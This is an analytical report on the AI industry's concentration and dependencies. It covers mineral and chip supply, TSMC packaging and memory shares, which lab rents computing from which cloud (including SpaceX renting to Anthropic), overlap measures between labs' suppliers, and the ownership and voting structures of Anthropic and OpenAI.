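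At the far end of the chain, Akimitsu measures minerals by country. China produced about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, for a score of 9,804, up from 9,401 in 2020. This score measures one government's reach, not how many Chinese companies make gallium. Gallium occurs in tiny amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and refineries can extract it as a by-product, so the concentration has little to do with geology. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate material between bauxite and aluminium, and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium output. Adding suppliers would therefore be much easier than building a rival to ASML, and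 could happen within years if someone paid for the equipment.

### Rival chips from the same factory

A lab that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on the same manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI lists the TSMC process used to make each major accelerator. Chipmakers name these processes in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer technology. Epoch AI also estimated how much packaging and memory each chip designer used in 2025 by multiplying the amount in each chip by the number of chips produced.

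| Designer | Recent chips and TSMC process | Share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging | Share of HBM by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper and Blackwell, 5 nm family | 58.5% | 69% |
| Google | TPUv6, 5 nm; TPUv7, 3 nm | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | MI350, 3 nm | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | Trainium2, 5 nm | about 7% | 6% |

Epoch AI's estimates are close to those of outside analysts. TrendForce, for example, put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 percent. Amazon's packaging share in the table is the four companies' combined 87 percent minus the other three companies' shares.

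The packaging shares give an HHI of about 3,700, or 2.7 effective chip designers. If the unassigned 13 percent of capacity was idle, the HHI rises to about 4,900, or 2.0 effective designers. These shares usefully supplement the sales and installation figures because a chip uses packaging whether its designer sells it or keeps it. But all of these designers rely on one company, TSMC, to make and package their processors, and on the same three companies for memory. Switching between designers can protect a lab from Nvidia's prices and from dependence on its software, but not from a shortage at TSMC.

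The designers also compete for limited supplies. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four used 98 to 99 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and the designers' share fell to around 85 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how memory became the tighter constraint. By the last quarter of 2025, the four were using 97 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Major customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

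When supplies are this tight, one chip designer's success can hold back the others. Nvidia's share of HBM rose from 46 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025, partly because its newer chips carry more memory. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst's claim that a shortage of TPUs forced Google to buy large quantities of Nvidia's chips. If so, even a company with its own successful chip can end up depending on its main rival in chip design.

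TSMC considerably influences this contest because it decides how to divide its capacity. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* reports that Nvidia reserved 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's output. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives estimates that AMD's share of packaging demand will grow from about 9 percent in 2026 to 20 percent in 2027. A shift from Nvidia to AMD would lower the HHI for chip designers but leave the index for packaging unchanged.

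The processors themselves were easier to obtain in 2025. The four designers used only about 10 to 12 percent of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, and phones and computers took much of the rest. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together. AI companies could therefore get more capacity by outbidding phone makers. This is becoming harder. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* forecasts that AI will take 86 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027. AI companies would then mostly be bidding against one another.

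There are some signs of an alternative to TSMC. Samsung has been seeking orders for custom AI chips, and Wccftech carries a report that Google will use Intel's packaging for its next TPU. This would make Google less dependent on TSMC for packaging, but Google would still need memory from the same three suppliers and an advanced factory to make the processor.

### China's partly separate supply chain

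Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. This figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise China's share to between 6.5 and 13 percent.

Smuggling also affects estimates of who supplies China. Jackson and Hogg cite an estimate that Nvidia had 54 percent of the Chinese accelerator market in 2025 and Huawei 28 percent, for an HHI of at least 3,700. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia during the past year, measured by the chips' rated performance, after tighter US controls paused Nvidia's official exports. Its median estimate of the Nvidia computing power sold officially to China since 2022 is only 400,000 H100-equivalents, but smuggled chips would raise that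 total to between 700,000 and 2 million. If Huawei made nearly all of the other legally acquired chips, its total would be roughly 600,000, so Nvidia may well still be ahead.

China's own chips have also depended on foreign suppliers. In December 2024, just before new US restrictions on memory exports took effect, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers. That is enough for about 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators, which use four stacks each. The share of world HBM going to buyers outside the four US designers fell from 36 percent that quarter to 15 percent the next. The timing suggests that export controls were a major cause of the separation between the two supply chains, and that China had a stockpile when it began.

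Chinese companies have made progress in DRAM, the ordinary memory chips that manufacturers stack to make HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT increased its share of DRAM revenue from 4 to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026. But no Chinese company appears among the HBM leaders, and none sells an alternative to ASML's most advanced machines. Chinese companies also rent US-designed chips in foreign data centres, which US rules still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. Although China has its own chip designers and buyers, its supply chain is therefore only partly independent.

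A global HHI can be misleading when buyers in different countries can't use the same suppliers. Suppose one company supplied every Chinese lab and had 5 percent of the world market, while another supplied everyone else. The global HHI would be 95² + 5², or 9,050, which is below the 10,000 of a monopoly, even though every lab had only one supplier. An index for US labs should leave out suppliers they can't use.

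The correction is small where China's share is small. Removing the 5 percent of computing power that Chinese companies own raises the possible HHI range for the five hyperscalers from 1,154–1,691 to about 1,280–1,870, so the top of the range is just past the threshold for high concentration. The correction matters more in DRAM, where the HHI for mid-2026 is about 2,750, or 3.6 effective firms. For a buyer that can't use CXMT's chips, the HHI is about 3,270, or 3.1 effective firms. Global and US indexes are almost the same for advanced packaging and lithography, because TSMC dominates the first market and ASML the second under either index.

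## Mapping which labs depend on which suppliers

An HHI for each layer measures how concentrated the suppliers are, but it doesn't show which labs buy from them. Suppose two equal labs rent from two equal cloud companies. The cloud index is 5,000 whether each lab uses a different cloud or both labs split their business evenly between the two. But a failure at one cloud would stop only one lab in the first case, while in the second it would halve the capacity of both. An analyst can distinguish these cases with a table that has labs as rows, suppliers as columns and shares of supply as entries.

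### Building the table

Each row shows what share of one lab's computing comes from each supplier, so its entries add up to 100 percent. Multiplying each entry in a supplier's column by that lab's share of the group's computing power, then adding the results, gives the whole group's dependence on that supplier. For example, a supplier that provides half the computing of a lab with 30 percent of the group's total, and serves no other lab, provides 15 percent of the total.

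Each layer needs its own table, since labs that rent from different clouds may use the same chips. An analyst who knows which chips each cloud runs can work out the chip table from the cloud table. For example, if a lab gets 60 percent of its computing from a cloud where Nvidia chips supply 90 percent of the computing, it gets 54 percent of its computing from Nvidia chips through that cloud. This works only if the cloud gives all its customers a similar mix of chips. Amazon doesn't, since Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI.

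The analyst also has to decide who counts as the supplier, because cloud companies rent machines from one another. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPUs it rents from other companies were arriving late. A lab that uses those GPUs has a contract with Microsoft but also depends on their owner. Companies rarely disclose which customer uses which rented machines, so it is more practical to count the company that signed the contract with the lab as the supplier.

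It can also be unclear which computing to count as a lab's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this could take up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's fleet. If OpenAI gets 80 percent of its fleet from Microsoft, counting those machines as OpenAI's would raise Microsoft's share to up to 84 percent.

### Commitments, options and double counting

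Securities filings are the best source for the entries, because a company can face legal liability for false statements in them. Anthropic published its first, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has no public filing, so its row must come from its suppliers' filings, company announcements and press reports. Google and Meta file accounts for the whole company and don't list what their AI labs use.

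Most of these sources report how much a lab has agreed to buy over many years, which can be very different from what it uses now. By November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At its third-quarter rate of $9.86 billion a quarter, Anthropic would need almost 23 years to spend the full amount. Only $70.7 billion was due within a year, and about half was due after 2030.

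Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reached a much lower figure of up to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of agreements to $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity. Such differences were possible because, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic left the totals in its table of commitments blank and excluded the later capacity from that table. An amendment on November 2 gave a total of $895.4 billion, which grew to $900.9 billion eight days later.

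Some of the reported amounts are minimums and others are maximums. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. That figure equals the minimums Zinner lists for Amazon, Google and Microsoft plus the most Anthropic might pay SpaceX. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements in 2027, so the true minimum is lower.

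Other commitments depend on events that may never happen. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either carry termination rights or depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of this to fall due by September 2027. A supplier may also be far too small to build what it has promised without borrowing heavily. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the labs' commitments to the data centre company Nscale at 3,133 times its annual revenue, compared with 9.9 times for Oracle.

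Spending targets are even weaker evidence. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) reported that OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. Neither figure is a list of orders, so neither can fill in a cell of the table.

A contract can also appear twice when the buyer and the seller both disclose it. *Meet the Father of Claude* (inter.capital) reports that SpaceX's prospectus described a deal with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month, or up to $45 billion through May 2029. Anthropic's October filing put its SpaceX agreements at up to $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two filings and showed that the companies had amended their deal in between. Adding the two figures would give $165.5 billion and probably count much of the same capacity twice.

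### Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented of any independent lab's because of the amended filing. Sean calculated the yearly figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft by spreading each contract's minimum evenly over its term.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
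| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | about $37 billion at full delivery |

Google and SpaceX are about equal in total contract value, but SpaceX is well ahead in yearly spending. At full delivery, it would receive more per year than the minimums for the three other companies combined. A table based on total contract values therefore gives too much weight to long contracts. Amazon's ten-year deal, for example, is almost as large as SpaceX's but would supply far less computing in 2027 unless Anthropic spends well above the minimum.

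The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31 percent of the total in the November 2 amendment. Anthropic must pay these minimums even if it uses less capacity. Much of the remainder is for capacity that Anthropic will lease more directly. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners will find the buildings and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will rent the computing capacity for $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini describes the plan as a way to depend less on suppliers that are also competitors.

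Those suppliers also bring in customers. Cloud marketplaces, where companies buy Claude through a provider such as Amazon, produced 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion. If Anthropic lost a large cloud partner, it could therefore lose customers as well as machines. A table of computing suppliers leaves out this second dependence, so Anthropic also needs a table with sales channels as columns.

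### The five labs and their suppliers

The end of 2025 is the best date for comparing all five labs because Epoch AI has estimated each lab's total computing power for that date. The shares are much rougher estimates than those totals.

| Lab | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | little or none | little or none | about 80% | about 20% | none | none |
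| Anthropic | at least 46% | up to 54% | little or none | little or none | none | none |
| Google DeepMind | none | nearly all | none | none | none | none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | unknown | some | unknown | unknown | most | none |
| SpaceXAI | none | none | none | little or none | none | nearly all |

OpenAI rented computers mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The estimate that Microsoft supplied 80 percent of them is based on OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft's true share of the computers at the end of the year may have been well below 80 percent, because cost of revenue covers serving customers but not research, the payments probably include Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's sales, and Oracle and CoreWeave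 were growing as suppliers.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used 52 percent of Anthropic's power, which implies that they made up about 46 percent of its computing. Amazon's total share was higher because it also rented Nvidia chips to Anthropic, and Google supplied most or all of the rest. The estimate is quite uncertain, since Epoch AI's range for Trainium2's share of the power is 35 to 70 percent, which implies 29 to 64 percent of the computing.

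The labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly use their parent companies' computers. Meta also rents computing capacity from other companies, including through a $10 billion contract with Google Cloud, but public sources don't show how much of that capacity goes to its AI lab.

Weighting the rows by each lab's computing power gives an HHI for the suppliers. If Meta's lab used only Meta's machines, and Google supplied between half and all of Anthropic's computing outside Trainium, the suppliers' HHI is between about 2,080 and 2,310. The HHI for the five labs themselves is 2,219. So at the end of 2025, the companies that provided the labs' computers were about as concentrated as the labs, because three of the labs used their parents' machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented from different clouds. The labs relied more on shared suppliers further up the supply chain.

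### SpaceX rents computers to its rivals

The dependencies in the table changed in 2026, when SpaceX began renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Between May and October, Anthropic signed a series of agreements to rent SpaceX's Nvidia chips. Zinner reports that Anthropic's spending under these agreements will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

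If Anthropic paid the earlier rate of $1.25 billion a month throughout the third quarter, SpaceX received $3.75 billion, or 38 percent of Anthropic's compute bill. A rival that supplied none of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 may have become its largest supplier within nine months. The 38 percent estimate could be wrong if SpaceX delivered capacity late or the later agreements raised the payments before October.

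The arrangement is also easier to end than Anthropic's other large cloud contracts. Either company can give 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX depends on Anthropic too, because Anthropic is its largest customer, according to a Bloomberg report that Cape Fear Advisors cite.

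Less is public about Google's deal. Epoch AI lists Google as a SpaceX customer, but Google may use the machines for its cloud business or other products, in which case Google DeepMind's row wouldn't change. Google also rents computers to Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's work could in principle run on SpaceX's machines through Google.

### Supplier overlap

The table makes it possible to measure how far two labs share suppliers. For each supplier, take the smaller of the two labs' shares, then add the results:

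overlap(A, B) = min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) + … + min(aₙ, bₙ)

Here a₁ is the share of lab A's supply that comes from supplier 1, b₁ is the same share for lab B, and so on. The overlap is 0 if the labs have no supplier in common and 1 if their rows are identical.

Suppose one lab gets 60 percent of its computing from supplier X and 40 percent from Y, while another gets 50 percent from X and 50 percent from Z. The smaller of the two labs' shares is 50 percent for X and zero for Y and Z, because only one lab uses each of them. Adding these gives an overlap of 0.5.

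Grouping suppliers can raise the overlap but never lower it. If the analyst merged Y and Z into an "others" column, the toy labs would have 40 and 50 percent in that column, and their overlap would rise to 0.9 even though they share only X. The safe approach is to calculate the overlap twice, once as if the labs' unnamed suppliers were all different and once as if they matched as far as possible.

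OpenAI and Anthropic had near-zero overlap in cloud suppliers at the end of 2025, since their main suppliers were different companies. Their newer contracts overlap more because both labs have large commitments to Amazon. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. It lists about $300 billion from OpenAI to Oracle, $250 billion from OpenAI to Microsoft, and $248 billion from the two labs together to Amazon. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from the Amazon total leaves $138 billion for OpenAI.

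| Lab | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Oracle | SpaceX | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | not listed | 34% | 41% | not listed | 6% |
| Anthropic | 16% | 18% | 7% | none | 18% | 41% |

The smaller of the two labs' shares is 16 percent for Amazon and 7 percent for Microsoft, so the overlap is at least 0.23. It reaches a maximum of 0.29 if OpenAI's unnamed suppliers all serve Anthropic too. These bounds also depend on the total used for Anthropic. Using its $900.9 billion of obligations, which include leases and supporting infrastructure, lowers the minimum to 0.17, while counting only its cloud purchases, about $480 billion, raises the maximum to 0.34. AIStockWire is a market-news site and its figures include maximum contract values, so these estimates are a rough guide to how much the labs will rely on the same suppliers.

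At the chip-designer level, OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, so its overlap with Anthropic was roughly Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing. Amazon's chips supplied 46 percent of that computing, so the overlap was at most about 0.54. If Nvidia and Google each designed the chips for half of the rest, the overlap was 0.27.

The overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's chip suppliers had probably risen by the third quarter of 2026, because SpaceX's machines use Nvidia chips. If SpaceX provided 38 percent of Anthropic's supply, the overlap was at least 0.38. If the other 62 percent had the same mix of chips as in 2025, it was about 0.55. Both estimates weight chips by dollars spent and assume that OpenAI still used almost only Nvidia chips.

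The overlap is close to 1 at the chip-factory level because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC. Uncertainty about the labs' clouds and chips therefore hardly affects this figure.

The overlap grew partly because the labs tried to diversify. OpenAI's contract with Amazon reduces its dependence on Microsoft, and Anthropic's contract with Microsoft reduces its dependence on Amazon and Google. Each lab will depend less on any one cloud, but more of the clouds will serve both labs.

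### A map from 13,000 documents

Building a table by hand is practical for five labs, but the wider industry has thousands of companies. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 providers of AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Mistral and DeepSeek, and searched Google for each one month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, using terms such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". The searches produced over 13,000 documents, mainly news articles, press releases and company blogs.

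A language model read each document twice and listed the pairs of connected organisations. For each pair, it recorded a short description, the supporting evidence and the type of relationship, such as investment or the supply of a product. It also recorded whether the relationship was proposed, established or over, and which side was upstream.

Cen and colleagues then merged different names for the same organisation, so that DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google. They removed relationships that had ended and organisations that were rarely mentioned. They counted a relationship only once if several documents described the same type of relationship between the same pair in the same month. These steps reduced 100,079 extracted relationships to 37,472 links among 4,520 organisations and governments.

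Of 50 randomly chosen relationships checked against the original pages, 45 were correct in every field examined, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked because the sources were unavailable. This suggests that few entries are false, but it doesn't measure how many relationships the searches missed. The method relies on public English-language pages, so it leaves out private deals and probably much of the Chinese industry.

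Google had the most links, at 1,345, followed by Nvidia with 1,163, Microsoft with 1,031, OpenAI with 981 and Anthropic with 771. Google also ranked highest for betweenness, which measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. OpenAI led on PageRank, which gives more weight to links with well-connected organisations. Nvidia reached 1,817 organisations within two steps downstream, more than any other organisation.

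Cen and colleagues chose 36 organisations as starting points, and all 15 of the most-linked organisations were among them. The ranking by links is therefore useful for comparing those 36 with one another but is weak evidence about other organisations. TSMC was not a starting point, but it ranked first on a separate score for how far upstream an organisation sits. That result fits the market-share evidence better than the link counts do.

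Cen and colleagues also calculated an HHI from each organisation's share of the links, using a scale from 0 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 10,000.

| Part of the network | Organisations | HHI (0 to 1) | HHI (usual scale) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3,677 | 0.020 | 200 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.012 | 120 | 83.1 |
| Supply of products and services | 1,705 | 0.025 | 250 | 39.7 |
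| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 540 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 260 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 360 | 27.6 |

Computing and hardware is the most concentrated part of the network, with 740 companies but an effective number of 18.4. Across the whole network, the best-connected tenth of companies have about 80 percent of the links.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The share of links held by the top tenth has trended upward, as has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. But the effective number has also risen, which means the HHI has fallen. The top tenth's share, the Gini coefficient and the effective number can all rise together when many small companies join a network and the number of large ones also grows.

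An algorithm that groups organisations with many links to one another placed OpenAI in a community with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic in one with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. This separation matches the near-zero cloud overlap between the two labs at the end of 2025. Google and Nvidia each anchored a separate community, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei shared another. But about 55 percent of links cross between communities. Within computing and hardware, Nvidia had direct links to 165 organisations in other communities, more than three times as many as AMD, which came second.

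These results show who deals with whom, but little about market power. The HHI of 540 for computing and hardware is far below the HHI of at least 7,396 for sales of AI accelerators because the network index gives every link the same weight. Suppose one supplier has a $300 billion contract and 99 others have contracts worth $1 million each. Counting contracts gives each supplier a 1 percent share and an HHI of 100, while measuring by value gives an HHI of almost 10,000. Cen and colleagues make the same point and say that weighting by revenue would probably show higher concentration.

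Publicity distorts the count too. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data, and each month adds new links even if their contracts haven't changed. A supplier that has few customers and gets little publicity has hardly any links. ASML, despite its monopoly, sells its most advanced machines to only a handful of manufacturers, and it isn't among the ten companies that best connect different communities in computing and hardware. The dataset is most useful for finding suppliers that an analyst has overlooked, but the analyst still has to work out their shares from contracts, spending or deliveries.

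## Finding out who owns the labs

Many of the companies that supply the labs also own part of them, so an analyst needs a second table, with investors as rows and labs as columns. Each cell should give the investor's share of the lab's profits, its share of the votes and any right to increase its stake. These can differ widely. Amazon, for example, owns about a seventh of Anthropic, has no ordinary votes, and holds notes that could raise its stake to almost a quarter.

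### Profits, votes and rights to acquire more

An investor's share of profits is normally the number of shares it holds divided by the total. Votes need a separate entry because a company can issue shares without votes, or votes without a claim on profits. Rights to acquire more shares include options and convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares).

Suppose a lab has 100 shares, and an investor holds 10 of them plus a note that converts into 10 more. The investor has 10 percent of the profits today. Conversion would create 10 new shares, raising the investor's stake to 20/110, or about 18 percent. Every other owner's stake would shrink to 100/110 of its current size. This shrinkage, called dilution, happens whenever a company issues new shares to someone else.

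The two sides of a deal often disclose different things in their securities filings. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus of November 10, 2026 with its partners' filings from that year and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Amazon and Anthropic reported values for the same convertible notes that differed by $15.7 billion. Share counts are therefore a safer basis for the table than reported values.

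### Why the sum invested is a poor guide

The sum invested is a poor guide to the size of a stake unless one also knows the share price. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and owned 14.6 percent of it at the November share sale. Nvidia paid $10 billion in that sale and got 0.91 percent. Amazon spent less than twice as much for a stake 16 times as large, because it invested when the shares were far cheaper.

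New funding rounds also dilute existing stakes, so an investor's share can grow much more slowly than its investment. The Japanese investment company SoftBank had put $34.6 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2025 and owned about 11 percent, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* and *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*. It then agreed to invest another $30 billion as part of a $122 billion round, which valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. The round multiplied each existing stake by 730/852, reducing SoftBank's 11 percent to 9.4 percent, and the new $30 billion bought 30/852, or 3.5 percent. SoftBank's investment therefore nearly doubled, but its stake rose only about two percentage points, to 12.9 percent. This matches the figure of about 13 percent that SoftBank has since reported.

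Investors also announce investments long before they pay the money. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into the same round, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The Information also stressed that the $122 billion consisted of commitments and that much of the cash would arrive later.

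| Investor and lab | Announced | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank in OpenAI | $30 billion | $30 billion, in three instalments from April to October 2026 |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion | $15 billion at first, the rest conditional |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $100 billion over time, later $30 billion | unclear |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | up to $10 billion | $10 billion in November 2026, probably under the same agreement |
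| AMD in Anthropic | up to $5 billion | $2.5 billion in November 2026 |

A delay in payment can change the size of an investor's stake. Siegler's *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's $10 billion would give it 2.6 percent of Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion. Cape Fear Advisors infer that Nvidia paid the $10 billion only in the November sale. By then Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so the same sum bought about a third as much of the company.

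### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic projected in a preliminary filing that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company after the sale and Google 13.7 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Those figures assumed a share price of $74. The final price was $83, so Google's fixed $10 billion bought 120 million shares instead of 135 million. Anthropic also enlarged the public offering. These changes lowered the stakes listed in the final prospectus to 14.6 percent for Amazon and 13.4 percent for Google.

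Even those figures are slightly out of date. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Dividing each holding by the new total of 13.37 billion shares gives 14.5 percent for Amazon and 13.3 percent for Google.

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. The table combines the closing announcement with the holdings that Cape Fear Advisors took from the final prospectus.

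| Holder | Shares (millions) | Share of profits | Share of general vote | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1,936 | 14.5% | none | notes convertible into 1,548 million shares |
| Google | 1,775 | 13.3% | none | $10 billion of further financing |
| Nvidia | 120 | 0.9% | none | not listed |
| AMD | 30 | 0.2% | none | up to $2.5 billion of shares |
| Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, each | 12 | 0.09% | none | not listed |
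| TSMC Partners | 6 | 0.05% | none | not listed |
| Founders' special share | one share | none | 50.1% | none |
| All ordinary voting shares | at most 9,462 | at most 71% | 49.9% | not applicable |

The rows for Nvidia and the smaller buyers count only what they bought in the private sale, so those figures are minimums. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) shows that $12.5 billion of the $26 billion was not new money, because Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted against financing they had already promised. If Nvidia's purchase also fulfilled its earlier agreement, only $3.5 billion was new.

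The face value of a convertible loan can be far below the value of the shares it converts into. Amazon lent $6.2 billion in exchange for notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At $83 a share, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion, or 25 times the loan. Some of the notes converted during the sale. Converting the rest would give Amazon 3,484 million of 14,914 million shares, or 23.4 percent. The final prospectus gives 23.6 percent because it leaves out the banks' extra shares.

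Amazon can't convert all the notes now because its contract caps its ownership at 12 percent and it chose not to waive the cap. Amazon already has more than 12 percent of the issued shares, so the contract presumably measures the cap against a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon may also be able to lend more. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a July Amazon filing showing $15 billion still available under its funding agreement with Anthropic.

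The choice of share total also affects the other owners' stakes. Cape Fear Advisors added up every share that Anthropic's employee plans, notes and other agreements could create and got 18.1 billion. With all its notes converted, Amazon would own 19 percent of that total and Google 10 percent. A smaller total leaves out the 847 million shares that an Anthropic subsidiary holds for a charitable fund, because any profits paid on them go back to Anthropic as long as the subsidiary keeps them. Leaving them out raises Amazon's present stake to 15.5 percent and Google's to 14.2 percent. Each total is reasonable for some purposes, but a comparison between labs should use the same kind for all of them.

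The votes follow different rules. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

- Class A shares, which the public bought, carry a claim on profits and one vote each.
- Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but no votes, except where the law requires them. Amazon's and Google's shares are all Class N, as are those in the private sale.
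- The single Class F share gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the general vote, and no profits.
- Class T shares let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board. They carry no profits or other general votes.
- Class E shares, for employees other than the co-founders, carry votes on a few matters and no profits.

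The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. Because 50.1 percent of the general vote isn't enough to choose most of the board, the table needs a separate entry for board seats.

Class N shares usually become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had, although the founders would keep their 50.1 percent. Votes can also move without a sale. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two charities had permanently given Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the right to vote their shares. An analyst should check both who owns each block of shares and who votes it.

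### OpenAI's owners

Most of OpenAI's row is estimated because its draft filing from June 2026 is still private. The most reliable starting point is its October 2025 restructuring, in which Microsoft received a 27 percent stake and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept control, according to Fortune (2025).

If Microsoft had bought nothing in the 2026 round, its stake would have been diluted to 27 × 730/852, or 23.1 percent. Verdict lists Microsoft among the investors but gives no amount. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank accounted for $110 billion of the $122 billion, and individuals bought about $3 billion, so Microsoft invested at most the remaining $9 billion, which would have added 1.1 percentage points. Its stake after the round was therefore probably between 23 and 24 percent.

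| Holder | Share of OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23–24% | estimated from its 27% in October 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation | at least 21% | estimated from a stake OpenAI valued at over $180 billion |
| SoftBank | about 13% | reported by SoftBank |
| Amazon | 1.8%, or 5.9% if it pays in full | estimated from the price of the 2026 round |
| Nvidia | about 3.5% | estimated from its $30 billion commitment |

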